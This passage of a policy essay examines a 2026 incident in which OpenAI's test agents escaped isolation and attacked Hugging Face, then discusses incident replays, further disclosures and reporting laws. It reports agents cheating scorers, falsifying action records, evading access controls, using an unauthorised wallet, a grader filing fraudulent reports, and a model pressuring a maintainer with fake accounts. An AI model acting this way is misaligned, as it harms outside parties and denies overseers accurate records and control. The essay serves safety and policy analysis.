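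Many of the agents had impossible tasks. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's makers that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken into in the required way. The agents had quickly found answers by cheating that would have passed, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

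OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people in charge of security incidents did not learn how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
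| 5 July | A shared software service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |

On 8 July, one day after testing resumed, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet by another route. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July.

The July repair shows a weakness in applying the usual accident-learning loop to AI agents. Engineers fixed the fault they found, as they would after an aircraft accident. But the agents still had impossible tasks and still tried to cheat, so they looked for another fault to exploit. Because an AI agent can adapt to a repair in a way that a microburst cannot adapt to airport radar, developers have to correct the agent's behaviour as well as the fault it exploited.

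### Which barriers held

The barrier between the agents and the internet failed, and several others were missing. OpenAI had a system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the instructions and automatic checks that restrain OpenAI's public products.

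OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That aim was reasonable, but the decision removed several barriers at once, much as one mechanic's mistake can disable two pumps. A risk estimate based on the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have been badly wrong.

Some barriers limited the damage. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. An agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the proposal was closed without taking effect. Some agents also refused to take part, or objected when another agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. But such objections were an unreliable safeguard. One agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent approved it.

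Afterwards, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires the monitoring system whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use software tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule of this kind, agreed in advance, could have closed the helicopter route near Washington. If OpenAI's rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

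The new safeguards also have weaknesses. A METR staff member and a Redwood researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a summary METR published in October.

### A warning shot, or a badly run test?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), and feared that there might not be another warning as clear. She found large teams of agents, though she had expected a few that had escaped separately. Some team members risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot.

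Cotra thought that within six months AI agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. Agents that did so could hide evidence from people, whereas the agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Her forecast is a personal judgement, and it assumes that agents' abilities will keep improving very fast and that their aims will become more ambitious.

In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the popular story of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem. The companies' own reports give her some support. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks that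 were too difficult or impossible.

Those mistakes explain how the agents got out, but they don't fully explain why so many agents tried. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that the training had rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. A better-isolated test would have protected Hugging Face but left this tendency in place.

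The outside investigation was also narrower than an accident inquiry. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied in their analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed. The Institute for Security and Technology had pointed out in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that the review would not be a full search for root causes.

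### Incidents that came to light months later

After the break-in, OpenAI began publishing other cases in which its models had done things nobody had authorised. By 16 October the list had 19 entries (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest dated from January and most from May or June. OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed most of them until months later.

In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The site's access controls blocked it at first, but it found a way round them. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another AI model graded the work and marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right, so the grading did not consistently discourage the behaviour. OpenAI later improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet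 during training and testing.

In another case, on 26 June, a model finished its task by making a payment with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September. In the newest entry, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on what it had found in an evaluation. This is particularly worrying because developers use graders to catch misbehaviour in other models.

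Most pilots who stray from their assigned altitude know within minutes, but AI companies may have to search enormous records to find out that anything happened. The dates on OpenAI's list may therefore reflect when the company searched as well as when its models misbehaved. A list of 19 cases cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many tasks the models completed or how many cases the company missed. OpenAI said the same about six cases it published in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

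The delay matters more when an agent has entered someone else's system. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age, reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI did not name the website in the hospital bed case, so it is unclear whether that case and the Medicare breach are the same event.

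The portal's barriers, whatever they were, failed to keep the agent out, and for about three months the government had no reason to check them. Even a harmless breach can reveal a weakness that a criminal could use, and the system's owner usually needs to know about it sooner than a regulator does.

OpenAI had also kept quiet about an incident on a German-language wiki for programmers, where its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits from mid-May. The company explained that the case was similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Similar cases are still worth reporting even when they reveal no new type of failure, because they help show how often a failure happens and whether a repair has worked. People in American aviation could see that wind shear was a pattern only because investigators recorded each accident,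 including those that resembled earlier ones.

### Running an incident again

AI developers can often put the same model back in the same situation, change one thing, and see how often it repeats the behavior. An air crash investigator cannot rerun the crash of Flight 191 with the throttles in a different position. The ability to rerun an incident could be AI's greatest advantage over older industries in learning from failure.

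The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used this method after an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and was running without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

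The institute replayed the scenario to test whether the model had attacked because it did not realise that the target was a real person (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). In some replays it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked no less often. When the institute asked it separately about such an attack, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. So a lack of information does not explain the behaviour well, and asking a model what it thinks of an action is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. An inquiry into the original event alone could not have established either point.

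OpenAI did something similar after the break-in, building a test that measures how often a model tries to break into the surrounding computer systems while working on ExploitGym tasks. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but it does not show that they would have stopped all 1,200 agents, since a few successes might have been enough to start the message board.

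Measuring a very low rate of misbehaviour requires many replays. If a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs and a new safeguard makes this a hundred times rarer, the new rate is 0.2 per cent. By the rule of three, developers would need about 1,500 runs without misbehaviour to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than that. They might manage this in a day for a short task. For a task that takes days, they could run many copies at once, but this would cost much more.

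Developers could also use replays to get the numbers missing from a precursor analysis. They could restore the situation of 27 June in an isolated copy of the network, let the agents continue, and count how often the agents attacked an imitation of an outside company. If this happened in 5 of 100 runs, the event that the on-call staff dismissed would have carried roughly a 5 per cent risk of such an attack. Nuclear analysts have to build this kind of estimate from the failure rates of separate parts.

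### What replays cannot settle

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. For example, an older model might attack in 40 of 100 runs and never mention a test. A newer model might mention a test in 50 of 100 runs and attack in none of those, but attack in 20 of the other 50. The newer model looks twice as safe overall, but it still attacks in 40 per cent of the runs where it does not mention a test. Comparing runs with and without such mentions helps, but a model may also recognise a test without saying so.

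Incidents that involve many agents are harder to repeat. Each agent at Hugging Face reacted to messages from the others, so a small difference at the start could have changed everything that followed. Repeating the whole event with 1,200 agents would count as one trial, not 1,200. Researchers could instead replay one agent's discovery of the message board, but they would learn little about how the group developed.

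Investigators also need access to the model. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the main model behind the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but outsiders who want to test OpenAI's explanation now depend on the company. After the break-in, METR proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would be able to rerun the models to try to reproduce the behaviour.

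A replay also depends on accurate records of the original event. The falsified records at OpenAI were crude, but in October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as they protect their most important security systems.

Reproducing a harmful action does not show that the model meant to cause harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on "model forensics", points out that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found harmless explanations. A model might delete a file because it misread an instruction or because it wanted to hide evidence. Investigators could replay the incident with a clearer instruction, and separately with a file that is useless as evidence. If the deletions stopped only when the instruction was clearer, a misreading would be the better explanation.

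### What companies have to report

OpenAI published much of this voluntarily. Platformer noted that no American law had required it to publish so much detail. Existing laws mainly cover severe harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

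- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

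Only the fourth definition can include an event that harmed nobody. The Hugging Face break-in caused no deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it under this law only if it met that definition. A lawyer could argue that it did, because some agents falsified records and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception. Another could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that nothing they did made 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. The Medicare breach and the wiki edits seem even less likely to meet the definition. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

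New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same term. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader and included events that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of severe harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. The governor signed the act only after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Audits could reveal incidents that a company had overlooked, which a duty to report cannot do alone.

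The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets the deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes two of these deadlines and notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

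| | Deadline | Do events without harm count? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases of deception | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | Only in narrow cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | A serious breach can count, but misbehaviour without a breach or measurable harm does not | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

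These deadlines would not have prevented the long delays of 2026, because they start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and OpenAI did not know about some of its cases for months. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also have more to report than one that does not. A law could correct this by requiring developers to monitor their agents and to check a sample of records within a fixed time.

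Other developers also learn little from the reports. California keeps them confidential, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish only a yearly summary that names no companies. European reports go to the authorities, not the public. A regulator that receives a report could warn other companies, but none of these reporting systems works as quickly as an airline's warning to its own pilots. In the 1970s, serious accidents in both aviation and nuclear power followed near misses, and the people who knew about those near misses had no good way to warn others. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones anybody can download, to match the abilities of its July models soon, so those companies need the same warning.

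### OpenAI's voluntary scheme

OpenAI has tried to fill part of the gap. Under a framework published in September 2026, any employee can report a suspected case of misalignment and ask the company to make it public, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a published report describes what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the problem. An event can qualify even if it harmed nobody and was not part of a pattern, which makes the framework much broader than the American laws.

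The framework's first six cases included models that left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users, and a model that invented financial figures. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) quotes OpenAI as hoping that others will investigate the same problems and test its explanations. The company also plans to agree on more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

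But OpenAI still chooses which cases the public sees, and the framework gives priority to new types of failure. Under that rule, OpenAI could have left out the wiki incident again. If one company reports its failures and its competitors do not, the public may also conclude that the most open company is the most dangerous. American aviation avoided this problem by having NASA collect pilots' reports and remove the names.

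### An equivalent of the pilots' system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers how such a system might work in the United States. It compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and its definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm. It identifies seven choices a designer must make, including who reports, who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made.

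The AI laws require companies to report a few severe events to a regulator that can punish them, whereas pilots report minor events voluntarily in return for limited protection from penalties. Aviation needs both mandatory and voluntary reporting, because nobody can keep a crash secret but a near miss may be known only to the crew.

Copying the pilots' reporting system exactly would not work for AI companies. A pilot who reports a mistake fears losing a licence, but an engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear losing a job or exposing the employer to a lawsuit. Protecting individual engineers from penalties would do little to address the company's own reasons for not reporting mistakes.

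Anonymity is also harder to preserve. Removing an airline's name hides it among dozens of others, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a description of how a model works or what it was doing might identify its maker. Some companies will still share cases anonymously, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two of them. A trusted organisation could hold the full reports and publish only the type of failure, its likely cause and the safeguard that stopped it.

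Reports should contain enough detail for others to repeat the event. A pilot can describe what happened in a page, but a useful AI report might include the model's instructions, the tools it had, the record of its actions and the results of any replays. Companies would object to publishing some of this. OpenAI, for example, allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of its models' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. It would be easier to give a full copy to an independent body and a shorter version to competitors.

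Some people want an equivalent of the NTSB for severe events. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum version of METR's report, argued that OpenAI should give investigators NTSB-level access and full editorial independence. If companies refused, the reader wanted a law to compel them after incidents above a set severity. METR's investigators had to negotiate access and depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They acknowledged considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and said this had influenced some wording decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An agency with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

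### Lawsuits and openness

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state considers the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's publications may help the state's case. The company wrote that the incident should never have happened, that it had not extended some of its strongest protections to the tests, and that early warnings should have led to a faster response. The IAPS policy brief *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to such an incident.

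Other companies may conclude that they should put less in writing. The US National Academy of Engineering found a similar fear of written records among firms that preferred to hear of near misses by word of mouth, and French charter airlines became less open about their faults after they lost passengers because of publicity.

The danger is greatest for events that nobody outside the company would discover. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits, and that it has a 10 per cent chance of coming out anyway. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of only $1 million. To make disclosure the cheaper choice, the law would need an additional penalty for concealment of more than $90 million:

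0.1 × ($10 million + $90 million) = $10 million

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which in this example would raise the expected cost of not reporting to only $1.1 million.

A company has less reason to hide an incident when the victim is likely to notice it. Hugging Face had detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI had little chance of hiding its role for long. When discovery is almost certain, even a small penalty for concealment is enough to make disclosure the better choice. Lawsuits over harm to outsiders therefore give companies less reason to stay silent than lawsuits over near misses would.

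OpenAI's behaviour so far gives mixed evidence. When it confirmed the wiki incident in September, 15 states had already demanded that it preserve evidence about the attack, according to The Next Web. It still published six more cases that month and another four in October. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it quiet while under pressure over Hugging Face. The disclosures and the earlier silence both came before California's lawsuit, so they cannot show how companies will respond to it.

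The case for accountability is also strong. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and could do nothing to make it safer. If companies never pay for such damage, they have less reason to spend money on isolation and monitoring, or to delay a test while they fix a problem. A rival that takes fewer precautions can then move faster. Full immunity would also let a company report an incident to escape the consequences, as critics of the FAA accused Southwest Airlines of doing with its uninspected aircraft.

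Aviation law protects some information about an accident without protecting the airline from liability. Under US law, people who sue for damages after an accident cannot use the NTSB's report as evidence, but they can use other evidence to show what the airline did. This lets investigators state a cause plainly without deciding who should pay.

AI law could similarly treat harm and near misses separately. A company would remain liable for breaking into somebody else's systems, but it could report a near miss promptly without giving plaintiffs a new document to use against it. The protection would not cover deliberate violations, late reports or repeated failures that the company had promised to fix. Under such a rule, OpenAI would still have to answer for the attack on Hugging Face. A company that saw agents reach the internet without permission, as OpenAI first did in late May, could warn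 everyone else before anybody was attacked.
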